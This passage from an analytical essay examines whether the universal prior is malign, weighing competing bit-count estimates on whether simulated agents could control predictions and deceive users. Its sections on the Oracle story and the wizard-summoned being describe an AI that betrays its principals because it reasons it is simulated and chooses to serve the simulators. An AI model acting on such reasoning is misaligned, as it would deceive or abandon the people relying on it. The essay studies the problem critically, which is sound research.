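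However, the result depends mostly on the entry for our place within q, which is the hardest to defend. Cohen estimates it differently. Like the direct program, the agents must pick out our camera from everything a program could point to, but they save bits by ignoring everything that isn't worth influencing. If the direct program takes D bits, the agents save S bits, and everything else in their program takes A bits, their total is A + D − S. The 10,300 bits cancel out when we compare this with D, so the agents' program is shorter only if S is greater than A.

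In the table, A is 406.6 bits and S is 10,200 bits, so the agents win easily. But if only one sequence in a quadrillion is worth influencing, a figure Christiano once used as an example, S is only about 50 bits and the agents lose by 357 bits. Christiano's own estimate of A is far lower. He thinks the agents might have a millionth or a billionth of the prior's weight once we set aside programs that do nothing interesting, which makes A about 20 to 30 bits. With a billionth of the weight, the agents would win by a factor of a million even if S were only 50 bits.

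Christiano prefers to count the predictions the agents want to influence and take the logarithm, because it is hard to estimate a fairly small number as the difference between two enormous ones. That is sensible, but nobody knows the count either. If most of the 10,000 bits specify a branch of quantum history, and important users exist in a vast number of branches, specifying our place within q could take thousands of bits. The argument works only if importance is rare among the things that programs can point to. It probably is, since most ways of reading bits out of a universe yield nothing anybody would use, but the size of the advantage is a guess.

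### Sixteen bytes and a megabyte

Xu tries to replace some of these guesses with estimates. Programmers competing to write the shortest code have produced versions of the Game of Life in 96, 39, 32 and 6 bytes, depending on the language. Xu takes the 6-byte version and adds 8 bytes for a starting pattern on an eight-by-eight grid and 2 bytes for the output channel, which makes 16 bytes, or 128 bits. Allowing for error, he suggests a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes for a universe of consequentialists with a channel they can control.

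The starting pattern is the doubtful part. Xu's evidence is that a pattern of only ten cells can grow forever in the Game of Life, and that a pattern of twelve cells can replicate itself in a related game. But neither growth nor replication is intelligence, and Xu says he is no expert on the matter. If intelligent life needs a much more carefully arranged starting pattern, describing it could take well over 16 bytes. His range allows for that, but at 1,000 bytes the agents take 8,000 bits to specify, nearly as much as the whole direct program in the ledger.

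But Xu argues that by the time people use the prior for an important decision, their data will imply that their universe has observers, that these observers developed the prior, that they are using it to make an important decision, and that they chose a particular universal machine. He thinks it reasonable to estimate this information at a megabyte or more. Any program that fits the data must then be at least a million bytes long, he argues, so specifying a universe with agents takes up a trivial share of that length and leaves plenty of bits to describe agents who care about this particular decision.

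A megabyte of raw observations doesn't imply that every program that fits them is a megabyte long, because a short program can print a lot of data. The direct program in the ledger accounts for our situation in about 1,300 bytes. Xu himself acknowledges "some cart-horse issues" with the figure.

Xu also estimates some of the savings separately. Perhaps one universe in a million to one in a billion uses a version of the prior that suits a given group of agents, which saves 20 to 30 bits, and perhaps one decision in a thousand is important enough, which saves another 10. Together these save at most 40 bits, much less than the 128 bits for his 16-byte universe. The rest of the saving has to come from ignoring all the places where nobody uses the prior, and Xu gives no separate figure for that. A commenter on his post asks for this kind of count, namely how many universes of consequentialists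 and how many people who use the prior for decisions have programs below a given length.

### Importance without the agents

The agents know two facts about their audience, and each narrows it. The *importance update* restricts it to people who use a universal prior for decisions that matter. The *lexical update* restricts it further, to people whose version of the prior favours the agents' own universe. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (nostalgebraist, 2024) quotes a passage in which Christiano combines the two updates by having the agents weight each place by its importance to them and by the share of its weight that the prior used there gives to the agents' universe and channel.

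A rival program could make the importance update directly, without any agents. It would search possible universes for important predictions and print the data behind them. It could predict as well as the agents do, and it would contain nobody waiting to deceive the user. One objector to Christiano argues that such a program must exist, because if predicting a sequence is unusually useful, there should be a simple reason why, and that reason should give a short description of the sequence. Christiano replies that a camera a robot uses to make decisions is no simpler than any other place on Earth, "just more important". A program that picked out the camera by its importance would need a definition of an important decision, whereas the agents only need to care about such decisions.

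Cohen made rough estimates for this comparison. He allowed 18 bits for consequentialists to emerge, 18 for a channel that has not yet started printing, 40 for good guesses about which channel they control, 15 for a decision to imitate q, and 5 for a decision to deceive. The total is 96 bits, compared with 30 for the rival that makes the update directly. On these estimates, the rival has 2^66 (about 7 × 10^19) times the weight. But Cohen's ranges were wide, from 18 to 150 bits for the guesses about channels and from 18 to 100 for the rival. During the exchange, he also lowered his estimate for the guesses from 40 bits to 25.

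Christiano thinks the comparison strongly favours the agents. The rival has to pick out an important predictor, while the agents can produce whatever signal is easiest for a short program to find. This is a good reason to expect that their channel takes few bits to specify, but it doesn't show that the channel and the motive together take fewer bits than a definition of importance. Neither side has written a program of either kind.

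### The version of the prior

The lexical update may give the agents an advantage even over this rival, because program length depends on the choice of universal machine. Suppose the agents' universe takes 300 bits to specify on one machine and 1,000 on another. A person who uses the second machine gives them 2^−700 times the weight that a user of the first would, so they have almost nothing to gain by imitating that person's data and concentrate on users of the first machine. The rival program must also locate those users, which requires a description of the machine.

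In a post from about six years ago, interstice accepted the importance update but doubted that the lexical update gave any net advantage. Our prior may use one machine, V, while our universe is simplest on a different machine, U. The agents with the most weight in our prior live in universes that are simple on V, and they will probably care most about other such universes, which may not include ours. The more the two machines differ, the more the agents gain from knowing that we use V, but the less likely they are to be interested in us. The post concluded that these two effects should cancel on average, leaving the agents with about the same weight as a short program that samples from q.

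Christiano replied, tentatively, that the mismatch counts against the direct program as well. Our prior uses V, so any program in it must describe our universe in the language of V. If the agents care about universes according to their simplicity on V, the mismatch counts once against each side. The direct program must also pick out the people who make important predictions, and among them those who use V, while the agents skip both steps.

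This persuaded interstice, who restated the argument with an importance function Q(X, Y). The function lists the places where people use machine Y for a universal prior, weighted by their effect on universes that are simple on machine X. Let K(Z) be the number of bits needed to describe Z in the language of V. Even if a short program for the function exists, which the argument simply assumes, the two costs are

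- rival program: K(U) + K(V) + K(us, given Q(U, V));
- agents: K(U) + K(us, given Q(U, V)).

Specifying agents whose motives favour universes like ours takes K(U) bits, but it doesn't take another K(V) bits, because the agents can infer V from the simplicity of their own physics. If describing U takes 200 bits and describing V takes 60, the rival needs 260 bits, plus those that locate us, and the agents need 200. The 60-bit difference multiplies the agents' weight by about 10^18. These formulas leave out the bits needed to specify the agents' universe and channel, so they don't establish whether the agents or the rival has more weight overall.

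The size of the saving depends on the length of a machine's description in its own language. Christiano expects even a simple interpreter (a program that runs other programs) to be far longer than a description of the simplest universes with life. Cohen doubts that the agents avoid this extra length. He argues that advanced agents can exist only in universes that support general computation, so universes that give rise to simple computations should be at least as common as universes that give rise to life.

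## Could simulated agents really control what the prior predicts?

Simulated agents can't deceive anyone unless they control the bits that their program prints, and Michael Cohen thinks they almost never could. In his version of the universal prior, each Turing machine has an input tape that it only reads, an output tape that it only writes, and several work tapes on which it calculates. The agents' whole universe is a pattern on the work tapes. Nothing comes back from the output tape, so the agents could study their physics indefinitely and still not know which parts of their world the machine prints.

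### Guessing the output rule

Cohen gives the example of a machine with ten internal states, two work tapes and one input tape. It reads a 0 or a 1 from each tape, so it can be in 10 × 2^3 = 80 situations. In each one it writes a 0, a 1 or nothing, which makes 3^80 possible output rules, or about 10^38. The agents have no evidence favouring any of these rules, and if they guess one and act on it, they lose about 127 bits. Cohen adds that for every rule that writes a 1 in some situation, an equally likely rule writes a 0. If the agents want the next bit to be a 1, they seem to have no way to make this more likely.

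Christiano replies that the agents want a 1 after a particular string, not more 1s in general. Suppose the user has seen 0110 and the agents want her to expect a 1 next. They try to send 01101. If the output rule swaps 0s and 1s, the machine prints 10010, which contradicts the user's first bit, so that program drops out of the mixture. In the programs that survive, the agents get the 1 they wanted. The symmetry adds one bit to the agents' program, but it also adds one bit to the direct program, which must specify which way round to print the camera's data, so the argument from symmetry fails.

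The 127 bits need a different answer. Christiano points out that none of the 3^80 rules would read out a camera either, because that would take many extra states. If our physics were the Game of Life, a camera's data might be stored as the magnetisation of a moving hard drive made of a huge number of cells, and the program would have to describe how to find and decode it. Agents who knew their physics could put the same data into a single cell over successive steps, or repeat it in many places. Cohen is right that they can't guess better than the true distribution of output rules allows, but they can ignore the rules they have no hope of influencing and prepare for the most probable of the rest. According to Christiano, the plan fails only if the rule that reads the camera is more probable than the best rule the agents can control.

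He admits that the camera has two advantages, though he thinks both are small. It exists earlier in history, and its world has less going on, so a rule such as "find something interesting and read from it" would come across it more easily. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* also considers whether some simple rules may read too fast for the agents to control. If a rule sampled a cell at every tick of the clock, the agents could work out their message in advance, but their physics might not allow any machine to change the cell that quickly. They would then have to use a slower channel with a longer description.

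Cohen eventually accepted that agents who write out a particular string of 1,000 bits make it slightly more likely that the output will contain that string. So the two sides disagree about how much control the agents have. If it takes something like 10,000 bits to locate our camera, even a blind guess that uses 127 bits would leave the agents with far more weight in the prior than the direct program, provided they can control the channel they guess. But Christiano's reply depends on the number of controllable rules, and nobody has counted them in even one simple universe.

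Cohen also doubts that the agents would want to deceive anyone. If they think they exist only because their machine's output has matched somebody's data so far, they have good reason not to interfere with that output, since one wrong bit could end their world. He guesses that 31 in 32 civilisations that tried to influence their output would do so only to survive. Christiano answers that these universes can't be switched off, because nobody is running them.

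But if nobody runs them, it is harder to see how the agents could affect the users' conclusions. Christiano thinks the most robust case is where the users simulate the early history of some civilisations to see whether those civilisations commit to this policy, because the commitment then has an ordinary causal effect on the users. He expects many people to disagree with him mainly on this point, and it remains unresolved.

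### The same update without the agents

Even if the agents could do all this, they would still have to outweigh the rival program that searches for important data directly. Cohen roughly estimates that this rival is 66 bits ahead.

For the agents' side, Cohen counted separately the bits needed for life to emerge, for the channel to stay silent until then, and for the agents to guess the channel correctly. Christiano suggested replacing all three with a program that searches universes for whatever signal such agents would find easiest to produce. S is the length of that search. The numbers below are Cohen's original estimates, because Christiano gave none.

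| What the program must specify | Cohen's count (bits) | Christiano's count (bits) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Life, a silent channel and a good guess | 76 | S |
| Decision to imitate important data | 15 | 0 to 15 |
| Decision to deceive | 5 | 5 |
| Total for the agents | 96 | S + 5 to S + 20 |
| Rival that searches for important data | 30 | 30 |

The second entry shrinks in Christiano's count because a search for deliberate signals will mostly find agents who have already decided to send them. Both programs must then pick out our camera from all the other important data. The table leaves this step out because it adds the same amount to both.

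The dispute therefore depends on whether a signal from the agents is easier to define than an important prediction, and by how many bits. To match the rival, the agents need to save at least 5 bits, and perhaps more than 20. Cohen's very preliminary guess was that the two searches were within 8 to 15 bits of each other. If the search for signals is 15 bits shorter, the agents need 20 to 35 bits in total. They could then be 10 bits ahead of the rival, with a thousand times its weight, or 5 bits behind, with a thirtieth of it. If the search is 15 bits longer, they are at least 20 bits behind and have less than a millionth of the rival's weight.

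Christiano expects the search for signals to be the shorter one, because the agents are free to choose the signal. Cohen replies that this search must also specify which signals take precedence and how to turn a physical mark into bits. He also notes that a narrower category can be easier to define. Prime numbers are rarer than numbers with fewer than six factors, but "prime" is probably simpler to search for. So we can't infer how many bits it takes to define the important predictions from how rare they are.

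The agents' freedom of choice probably gives them some advantage, but the advantage has to be of a definite size, and changing the universal machine could easily alter the difference in length between the two programs by more than 20 bits. Until someone fixes a machine and writes both programs, or at least bounds their lengths, the result depends on an unmeasured constant.

### Simulating someone who uses an uncomputable prior

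The forum author nostalgebraist raises a more basic problem. Agents inside a program are limited to what programs can compute, and no program can compute the universal prior. If the users have a device that goes beyond ordinary computation, the agents cannot simulate them. If the users have a computable substitute instead, the agents could simulate it, but nobody has shown that the agents' actions would affect its predictions.

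Charlie Steiner had already described a way around the first difficulty in 2022, in which the agents don't have to know what the prior would predict. They simulate the user's universe up to the moment somebody first consults the prior. An ordinary program can do this if nothing uncomputable has happened before then. The agents note the data the user is about to enter, then print it in their own universe, followed by the continuation they want her to see.

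Later consultations are harder, because the user's history now depends on an uncomputable answer. If the agents already control the answers, they know them in advance. Otherwise they can follow every possible answer separately, losing one bit for each bit of the answer. The direct program can't predict the answers either, so it loses just as much. The objection therefore fails if the user has the real universal prior.

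The objection is much stronger against anyone who uses a substitute for the prior. Suppose the substitute works by running many programs, including the one that contains the agents. To see what the user sees, the agents must simulate her universe while it simulates theirs, including all the irrelevant galaxies at each level. Every level slows the calculation down. When the innermost copy reaches the moment at which the user reads from it, that moment is long past in the agents' own history, so they can no longer change what they did. A practical substitute would also favour programs that run quickly, and a universe in which intelligent life has to evolve runs slowly. nostalgebraist concludes that the agents can reason well enough only about a prior they can't influence.

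Commenters replied that the agents need only understand the substitute well enough to influence it. One of ten experts advising a government can guess how officials will decide whom to trust, and use this to gain influence, without building a copy of the government. Another commenter imagines several people who each know different facts about a pyramid and have to find its volume. A good geometer who knows which facts each person has can work out who will get an exact answer, without modelling anybody's mind. Chess programs also play well when they treat moves far ahead as random, although a real opponent doesn't move randomly.

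But nostalgebraist doubts that the errors stay small. If the agents use an approximation of the user's prior, that approximation contains other agents, who need a still coarser approximation of their own users' prior, and so on. Small errors at each level might settle towards a stable answer, or they might grow until they determine the result. He compares this to the thin layer of air next to an aircraft's wing, which has a large effect on the forces on the wing. There is also no single approximation for the agents to study. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) points out that different approximations need not converge. The agents might therefore need to know exactly which one the user has.

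Christiano has worked on reflective oracles, a formal device for loops of this kind. Programs can query a reflective oracle about programs that consult the same oracle, and it randomises where no definite answer would be consistent. One commenter argues that this may leave the agents with nothing useful to send. If a universe always does the opposite of what the oracle predicts, the only consistent prediction is an even chance, which is noise. Another replies that if the agents have 2^100 possible actions and only two are consistent, the oracle has narrowed the choice by 99 bits. However, the set-up doesn't determine which of the two actions the oracle selects.

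Both commenters wanted a proper mathematical model, but neither had one. The question about approximations is unresolved, and it matters more than the one about the real prior because people could only build an approximation. Even *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, which describes coming to take the threat more seriously, expresses many reservations about whether the attack would work.

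### Would the agents bother?

In 2018 the forum author X4vier made several admittedly weak arguments against Christiano, about channels and resources. X4vier thought that reading output from either a camera or a simulated civilisation would require an awkward rule, so the agents would have no clear advantage. X4vier accepted Christiano's reply that the agents can look for the least awkward rule. This refutes the claim that the two sides are in the same position, but the size of the difference depends on how many rules the agents can control, which has not been measured.

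A better argument is that the influence may not be worth the computing it takes. The agents would have to simulate many kinds of universe to find the important users, and perhaps their own universe as well to find the channels. They would gain a little influence over somebody's beliefs, and might have to share that influence with many rivals. X4vier suggests they might prefer to use the computing time for something they value directly, such as simulating happy copies of themselves.

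Christiano and Xu both answer that the agents do most of the work once and can then use the results on many channels and in many universes. Large universes could also do work that small ones could not. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* discusses an abstract reasoner that might avoid full simulations, but a commenter there asks whether the reasoner would still have to simulate the aliens it reasons about.

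Christiano concedes that the agents may need an exact simulation of our history to match real data from Earth, which could take a great deal of computation. This doesn't protect a user who only reasons about the universal prior, because she can't check the historical details any better than the agents can. But the true prior, conditioned on real data, might be benign. He suspects that a few very large universes could run the exact simulation anyway. Nobody knows how much computation it would take or how much such universes could supply, so this objection also depends on an unmeasured constant.

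The agents' efforts might cancel out. If as many civilisations want to raise a prediction as want to lower it, they may all expect to achieve nothing and not try. Xu replies that one simple universe may have enough weight to dominate any given decision. If 100 universes have equal influence, the agents in each could act with a probability of 1 per cent and hope that no others do.

Under that strategy, if the draws are independent, there is a 37 per cent chance that no universe acts, a 37 per cent chance that exactly one does, and a 26 per cent chance that two or more do. Each universe must also settle its draw by a fixed calculation. If it uses random bits from the program's input, the prior includes both outcomes, and all 100 rivals still oppose one another in every decision, each with a hundredth of its former weight. The rivals might do better to agree on a compromise and all push for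 it.

But the objection fails for a simpler reason. If every civilisation stays out, the first to join in gains a lot of influence with little effort. Christiano argues that manipulation should therefore increase until the rewards no longer justify the effort, and that by then manipulators would hold most of the weight. Even if rivals do cancel out, two equally weighted groups pushing a prediction towards 0 and towards 1 leave the user with a probability of one half, whatever the evidence supports. Cancellation fails as a general defence of the prior, though it may reduce what any one civilisation can achieve.

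A more hopeful version of this argument assumes that the users and the agents are all beings in computable universes who use much the same reasoning to work out where they are. According to nostalgebraist, each would then realise that if they manipulate others, others like them will manipulate them too. They would all be better off leaving the prior alone, and then everyone could trust it. His critic replies that some universes may contain powerful but naive users, who can be deceived and pose no threat in return. The argument works only if such users are rare or unimportant, and nobody knows whether they are.

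### Is it a serious matter?

Steiner at first doubted that the universal prior was malign, but he changed his mind after making his own estimates. A person who lives for 80 years and takes in ten million bits a second receives about 10^16 bits. There are about 10^51 electrons on Earth, so a program that listed their states would be far too long to be a good explanation of what she sees. A program that simulates the whole universe from its laws and then picks her out is much shorter, and most of its length is needed to pick her out.

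The agents have to pick her out too, but only from the people who use the universal prior. If U of the N observers like her use the prior, the agents need about log₂(N/U) fewer bits than it would take to pick her out from all N. The difference is enormous when one person in an entire universe consults the prior once, and Steiner expects the agents to control her prediction in that case. If everyone consults it, the difference disappears and her prediction is probably safe. He makes an exception for unusual users, such as the first person in her universe to use the prior for a crucial decision.

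A commenter suggests making many copies of the predictor to weaken the agents' advantage. This might help if the copies were used for equally important decisions, but agents who care only about important decisions could ignore copies used for trivial ones. Steiner's formula shows why rare use is dangerous, but N/U is another constant that nobody has measured.

Steiner nevertheless considers the problem mostly a curiosity, because nobody has the universal prior. The approximations we use leave out universes that they can't simulate. A system could try to work out by abstract reasoning what the agents would print, but he thinks this would be extremely hard, because simple laws can produce complicated creatures, as our own universe shows, and it is usually unclear how a string of bits would serve their aims. He allows that there may be exceptions. If somebody rigged a bomb to destroy the universe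 whenever the prior's answer was 1, one could reasonably guess which answer the agents would prefer.

A reviewer of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* thinks this is much too reassuring. The reviewer imagines wizards who summon a highly intelligent being to save their world. The being wonders why it is itself and not a wizard or a milkmaid. It works out that many simple universes contain civilisations that would simulate its point of view and put the simulation somewhere a short rule could specify. Being in such a simulation would explain its observations in fewer bits than the ordinary story does, so it decides to serve the simulators instead of the wizards.

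According to the reviewer, the being needs only a preference for simple explanations, hypotheses that refer directly to its own observations, and enough intelligence to work out what other civilisations would probably do. It never runs another universe. A commenter doubted that anyone should be more than 95 per cent confident in such an argument, and suggested that an AI could stop and ask for help when its motives conflict. The reviewer answered that an AI that stopped at every small conflict would never get anything done, and that if it ignored small conflicts, the simulation hypothesis would still win because its lead in bits is so large.

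Steiner's reassurance is reasonable for a system that can only run programs and compare their output with its data, but the question is unresolved for a system that can reason about universes it can't run. The reviewer tells a story without formally analysing it, and Steiner's claim that the agents' wishes would be too hard to work out is also just a judgement about what a very capable reasoner could do.

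## If we might be simulated, is the prior wrong to say so?

Suppose Christiano is right about the bit counts, and most of the universal prior's weight belongs to programs in which somebody is simulating the user. Even then, the prior is mistaken only if it gives the simulators more weight than a careful person in the user's position would.

Cole Wyeth, who works on the theory of AIXI, used to trust the prior on this point. In *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, he recalls that he also expected Occam's razor to count against the simulators, much as it does against God. *Does SI Disfavor Computationalism?* (2025), an essay about consciousness, examines an argument that similarly assumes we should believe whatever the universal prior would lead us to believe. The essay accepts only the weaker claim that we should prefer simpler theories, and it lists malign priors among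 the reasons to doubt the stronger one.

### Copies and originals

The best-known argument that we might be simulated is Nick Bostrom's. Suppose that one civilisation in a thousand runs a million simulations of a period like the present, containing people with experiences like ours. There are then a thousand simulated versions of the period for every original. Someone who can't tell which kind she lives in, and who spreads her confidence evenly over all the versions, should be 99.9 per cent sure that she is simulated. She can avoid this conclusion by supposing that almost no civilisation becomes able to run such simulations, or that almost none of those able to do so run any. She can also reject the even spread, which is the kind of anthropic rule that self-sampling and self-indication supply.

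Wei Dai argued, in a reply that Wyeth quotes, that the universal prior would lead to much the same conclusion. He imagines two deterministic universes with the same laws of physics and different starting conditions. In one of them, people on some planet use the universal prior. In the other, a civilisation has colonised its universe and built a trillion full-scale replicas of that planet, with hidden nanobots that can alter crucial events. If K(X | Y) is the number of bits needed to describe X given Y, the two programs cost

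- the original planet: K(laws) + K(its universe's starting conditions | laws) + K(where the planet is | everything so far);
- one replica: K(laws) + K(the other universe's starting conditions | laws) + K(where the replica is | everything so far).

The nanobots add nothing to the second sum, because the whole project follows from the starting conditions and needs no further description. Dai concludes that each replica has roughly the same weight as the original, so the replicas together have vastly more. He has to assume that civilisations that build replicas aren't too much rarer than civilisations that use the prior, but they can still be much rarer. If only one in a million built a trillion replicas, the replicas would still outweigh the originals by a factor of a million.

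Dai's argument is weakest at the last term in each sum, which depends on how programs locate things, as it did for the observers in numbered rooms. If a program finds planets by their coordinates, a trillion replicas together weigh a trillion times as much as one. But if it looks for "the planet where people consult the prior", picking out one replica takes about 40 more bits, which cancels out their number. Someone replying under Wyeth's post takes this second view and denies that running a trillion simulations of a person multiplies that person's weight by a trillion. Nobody knows which kind of rule would be shorter, so Dai's argument shows only that the prior might match Bostrom's reasoning.

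Christiano has remarked that it would be absurd for everyone to infer that they are being dreamt because simulators favour realistic worlds. The inference isn't obviously absurd if simulators gain weight by making copies, since most people who draw it are then right. But in Christiano's own argument, simulators can gain weight simply by writing their output somewhere conspicuous. A single simulation could then outweigh the original by an astronomical factor, and it's hard to see why one well-placed simulation should convince everyone on the original planet that they are in it.

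### The honest Oracle

A belief can be reasonable for the system making the predictions and still ruin the people who rely on it. Matolcsi (2024), in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, makes this point with a story that doesn't need the universal prior. Humanity has built a superintelligent Oracle that honestly predicts what people will observe. A neighbouring alien civilisation is demanding territory. The humans ask the Oracle how likely their President is to approve of the outcome in ten years if they go to war, and how likely if they give in.

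By any normal calculation the humans would win, and the demands are unjust, so war looks better. The Oracle then reasons as follows.

1. Important decisions are rare in the real world, but it is cheap to run a short simulation that contains only an Oracle and its inputs. Millions of these could exist for each real decision, so the Oracle is probably in one.
2. A likely purpose of such simulations is to make Oracles in real universes think exactly this, and so to influence the civilisations that consult them.
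3. Across all the civilisations that might run the scheme, values like the aliens' seem to be more common than values like the humans'.
4. The simulators will therefore probably arrange for the President to disapprove after advice to fight, and to approve after advice to give in.

The Oracle reports that giving in is more likely to lead to approval, and the humans surrender their territory.

Matolcsi finds two faults in this procedure. First, the Oracle and the humans have different odds of being simulated. A poor farmer whose family the aliens have enslaved asks why anyone would simulate his life in such detail just to influence an Oracle. The Oracle agrees that this would be a good argument if he existed beyond the one sentence it heard him speak. If there are a million Oracle-only simulations for each real Oracle, the Oracle should be almost certain that it is in one of them, and the farmer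 should be certain that he isn't. The humans wanted an answer based on the farmer's odds.

The second fault, which Matolcsi considers more serious, is that the humans asked for a probability when they needed an expected value. Even if the simulations included all the humans, a real decision about territory would affect large parts of a universe, while a simulated one would affect only whatever the simulators had set aside. Suppose there are a million simulated decisions for each real one, but the real one controls a trillion times as much as each simulated one. Someone who wants to do as much good as possible should act as if the decision were real, because the real decision controls a million times as much as all the simulated ones combined.

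Matolcsi applies this to himself. While writing about simulations, he thought there was a decent chance he was in a short simulation that would end with a message of thanks in the sky. He still wouldn't have bet a friend $100 that the message would appear, because the money would be worthless if he won.

Critics in the comments doubted most of the steps. One thought that the Oracle makes an elementary error in concluding that it is simulated, and that detailed, consistent simulations would take a lot of resources. Matolcsi replied that the Oracle makes no mistake and is probably right that it is simulated. Another critic objected that the simulation hypothesis is compatible with everything, so it can't reveal what the simulators want. Matolcsi admits that the third step is speculative, but he expects a superintelligence to learn at least something about the simulators' values. He also suggests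 that all simulators might want us to hand power to an AI that works out the range of their values and serves it. If they did, there would be no need to guess which of them was in charge.

Matolcsi turns to the universal prior because this kind of counting breaks down in an infinite universe. He instead weights moments by description length, as UDASSA does. In the Oracle story, the simulators gain influence by running many simulations, while in Christiano's argument they may need only one in a place with a short description. Matolcsi thinks the two arguments are otherwise the same. He regards disputes about life in tiny universes as a distraction, because the simulators could live in universes like ours and just run more simulations.

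This is right about the motive, which is the same in both arguments. The remedy for the Oracle doesn't carry over, though. A stake a trillion times larger easily makes up for a million simulations, but in the earlier illustrative ledger of program lengths, the simulators led by a factor of about 10^2,948. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, so even if the real decision controlled all of them and the simulated one controlled a single atom, the simulated case would still dominate the expected value. A commenter on Wyeth's post describes this as a scam. Agents whose universe has far too much weight in your prior can offer you a small share of that universe, and by your own calculations it will seem worth more than everything you have. Comparing expected values protects someone whose weights are accurate, so the prior's accuracy still matters.

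### A prior with no place for its user

Wyeth came to think they aren't. In April 2025 he reported that conversations at a conference on the theory of agents, especially with Sam Eisenstat, had partly changed his mind. He realised that nothing in the universal prior favours hypotheses in which the data reach a predictor. The prior covers every way of reading bits out of a universe, including ways that record the inside of a star or a random cloud of dust. But we know that anything that makes inferences about our universe is part of it, so a person who asks what she will see next can rule out being dust before she looks at any data.

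Wyeth at first rejected Christiano's argument because the simulators' program has to pick out our planet too. He now accepts that this program saves bits by excluding every place without a predictor.

Some made-up numbers show how this could turn a reasonable suspicion into an error. Suppose that one place in 2^50 contains a predictor, so the direct program needs 50 bits to pick one out. Specifying the simulators' universe, channel and motives takes 30 bits, and the two programs are otherwise equal in length. The prior then favors the simulators by 20 bits, or about a million to one. But a person who already knows that she is a predictor shouldn't count those 50 bits against the direct hypothesis. For her, the simulators are 30 bits behind, and the odds against them are about a billion to one. Her odds differ from the prior's even though both are based on the same data and the same preference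 for simplicity.

Wyeth compares the prior's user to someone who believes that minds are separate from the physical world and hears this argument for God. You were very unlikely to be a thinking being rather than a rock, so perhaps another thinking being made you and takes an interest in you, and you had better find out what He wants. The argument is somewhat persuasive to a person who thinks she could have been a rock, but much less so to someone who takes for granted that only thinking beings ever consider it.

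The diagnosis explains why the mistake would persist despite much ordinary evidence. The data may show a laboratory, a computer and a programmer typing in the universal prior, but the direct program still needs bits to read out the data that reach that computer. AIXI has a similar gap, since it treats itself as outside the environment it acts on. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, try to state the resulting failures precisely and prove that they occur. The natural fix is naturalized induction, in which the learner treats itself as a physical part of the world it predicts. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* suggests that this might supply the missing update, but warns that civilisations could still compete to simulate such a learner.

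No machine in a computable universe can run the universal prior, so in one sense its hypotheses correctly exclude any machine that does. A robot would have to use an approximation, and Wyeth doesn't know whether the argument applies to approximations.

### How long would the suspicion last?

Wyeth has only partly changed his mind. He now thinks the argument has no obvious logical flaw, but that it requires many things to be true of the simulators' universe. That universe must be simple, and it must produce intelligent life by evolution, because if its program contained a ready-made definition of intelligence, a direct program could use the same definition to find our predictor and leave the simulators out. Life probably also has to evolve fairly early, because pointing to a very late moment can take a lot of bits. The inhabitants must then care a great deal about influencing other universes,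 have a lot of computing power to devote to it, and perhaps coordinate with rivals in universes they can't fully simulate.

The users' universe must also be computable and preferably simple, or the simulators will need far more simulations to include it. Its inhabitants must be able to work out roughly what the simulators want, since a threat from someone whose wishes you can't guess gives you no reason to do one thing rather than another.

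These demands conflict. A universe simple enough to have a lot of weight might be too limited to simulate ours, and if ours is simple enough for them to simulate with little compute, the direct program is short too. Wyeth thinks that even if all the demands were met, the simulators wouldn't start with a drastic advantage. That is far from the ledger's lead of 9,793 bits.

Wyeth adds that whatever advantage they have should shrink. A program in which simulators interfere must specify when they do so, and only so many moments can be specified in a few bits. About two million binary strings have 20 bits or fewer, so at most about two million moments can have descriptions that short. That is about two in a million of the first trillion or so steps of the data, and two in a billion of the first 2^50. Interventions at simply describable moments must therefore become rarer, and a user who sees one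 such moment after another pass normally should come to believe that she isn't in that kind of simulation.

How quickly she learns this depends on the simulators' lead. If she expected a 50% chance of interference at each important moment, each one that passed without interference would reduce their lead by one bit. A lead of 20 bits would last for 20 such moments, and the lead in the ledger would last for thousands. Wyeth concedes that the complexity of moments grows very slowly, so the fear of interference could affect people for many years, particularly around big decisions.

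Dai anticipated this kind of learning and suggested how the simulators could block it. They can stop each simulation soon after interfering with it and use the computing power to start a new one from the untouched history. Some simulations would then always match everything the user had seen so far. But Wyeth points out that a full description of each one must include the moment of intervention. The weights of all the possible moments add up to a finite total, so the weight left for interventions after step n must shrink towards zero as n grows, while the direct program's weight stays the same. New simulations can therefore slow the learning a great deal but can't prevent it forever, though it may still come too late for someone who faces an irreversible decision next year.

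Wyeth guesses that the universal prior probably isn't malign in practice. The counting argument supports this guess when the simulators have a modest lead.

### Refusing to be moved

A commenter on Wyeth's post suggests that the danger may have more to do with how an agent makes decisions than with what it believes. Simulators run these simulations only because they expect to influence somebody. If a user would never do what they want, they gain nothing by simulating her, so they don't, and she loses nothing by refusing. The commenter compares the probability, given everything the user has observed, that she is in the real world with the probability that simulators have reproduced all her observations in order to influence her. The prior is malign towards her if the second is larger, and a firm policy of ignoring the simulators is supposed to reduce the second to zero.

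The other side of the exchange asks where she gets her picture of the situation. Any agent needs a model of the world before it can reason about who is trying to influence it, and that model comes from the prior. A malign hypothesis might make her model predict that almost every available action leads to disaster, without any apparent demand from simulators. To disregard that prediction, she would have to believe it was untrustworthy, and that belief would have to come from the same prior.

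This objection is decisive for a pure predictor. The people in Matolcsi's story receive two probabilities and can't tell how simulators affected them. If they refuse to act on any number that simulators might have affected, they can't use the Oracle at all. Refusal is more likely to work for an agent that thinks explicitly about possible simulators and can tell which of its predictions depend on them. Even then, the simulators have to know that the agent will refuse. If a compliant user is worth a thousand times the resources needed to simulate her, simulating her is worthwhile to them as long as they think the chance that she will give in is more than one in a thousand.

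A bad prior can also mislead a causal decision theorist, who considers only what her actions cause. Another commenter feared that such a prior would lead agents into terrible bargains with other universes, and was told that a causal decision theorist would make no such bargains and would learn from experience if her beliefs were wrong. But suppose she thinks that 99.9 per cent of her copies are in simulations that reward obedience. She then expects obeying to cause the reward, so she obeys. If the reward never arrives, she will learn something, but perhaps only after she has irreversibly handed over power. Threats are worse, because someone who always obeys never finds out whether they were empty. The "hell" environment trapped Leike and Hutter's agent in the same way.

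The case for refusal also depends on what decision theorists call a logical counterfactual, which supposes that a fixed calculation had come out differently. This kind of reasoning has no formal theory, as the commenter who relies on it concedes. The user's decision doesn't cause the simulators to leave her alone, since they live in another universe and may have decided long ago. She has to reason that if her deliberation had come out differently, their prediction of it would have too. Both are fixed calculations, so at most one of the outcomes she is comparing is logically possible.

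## What does it mean to update on a logical fact?

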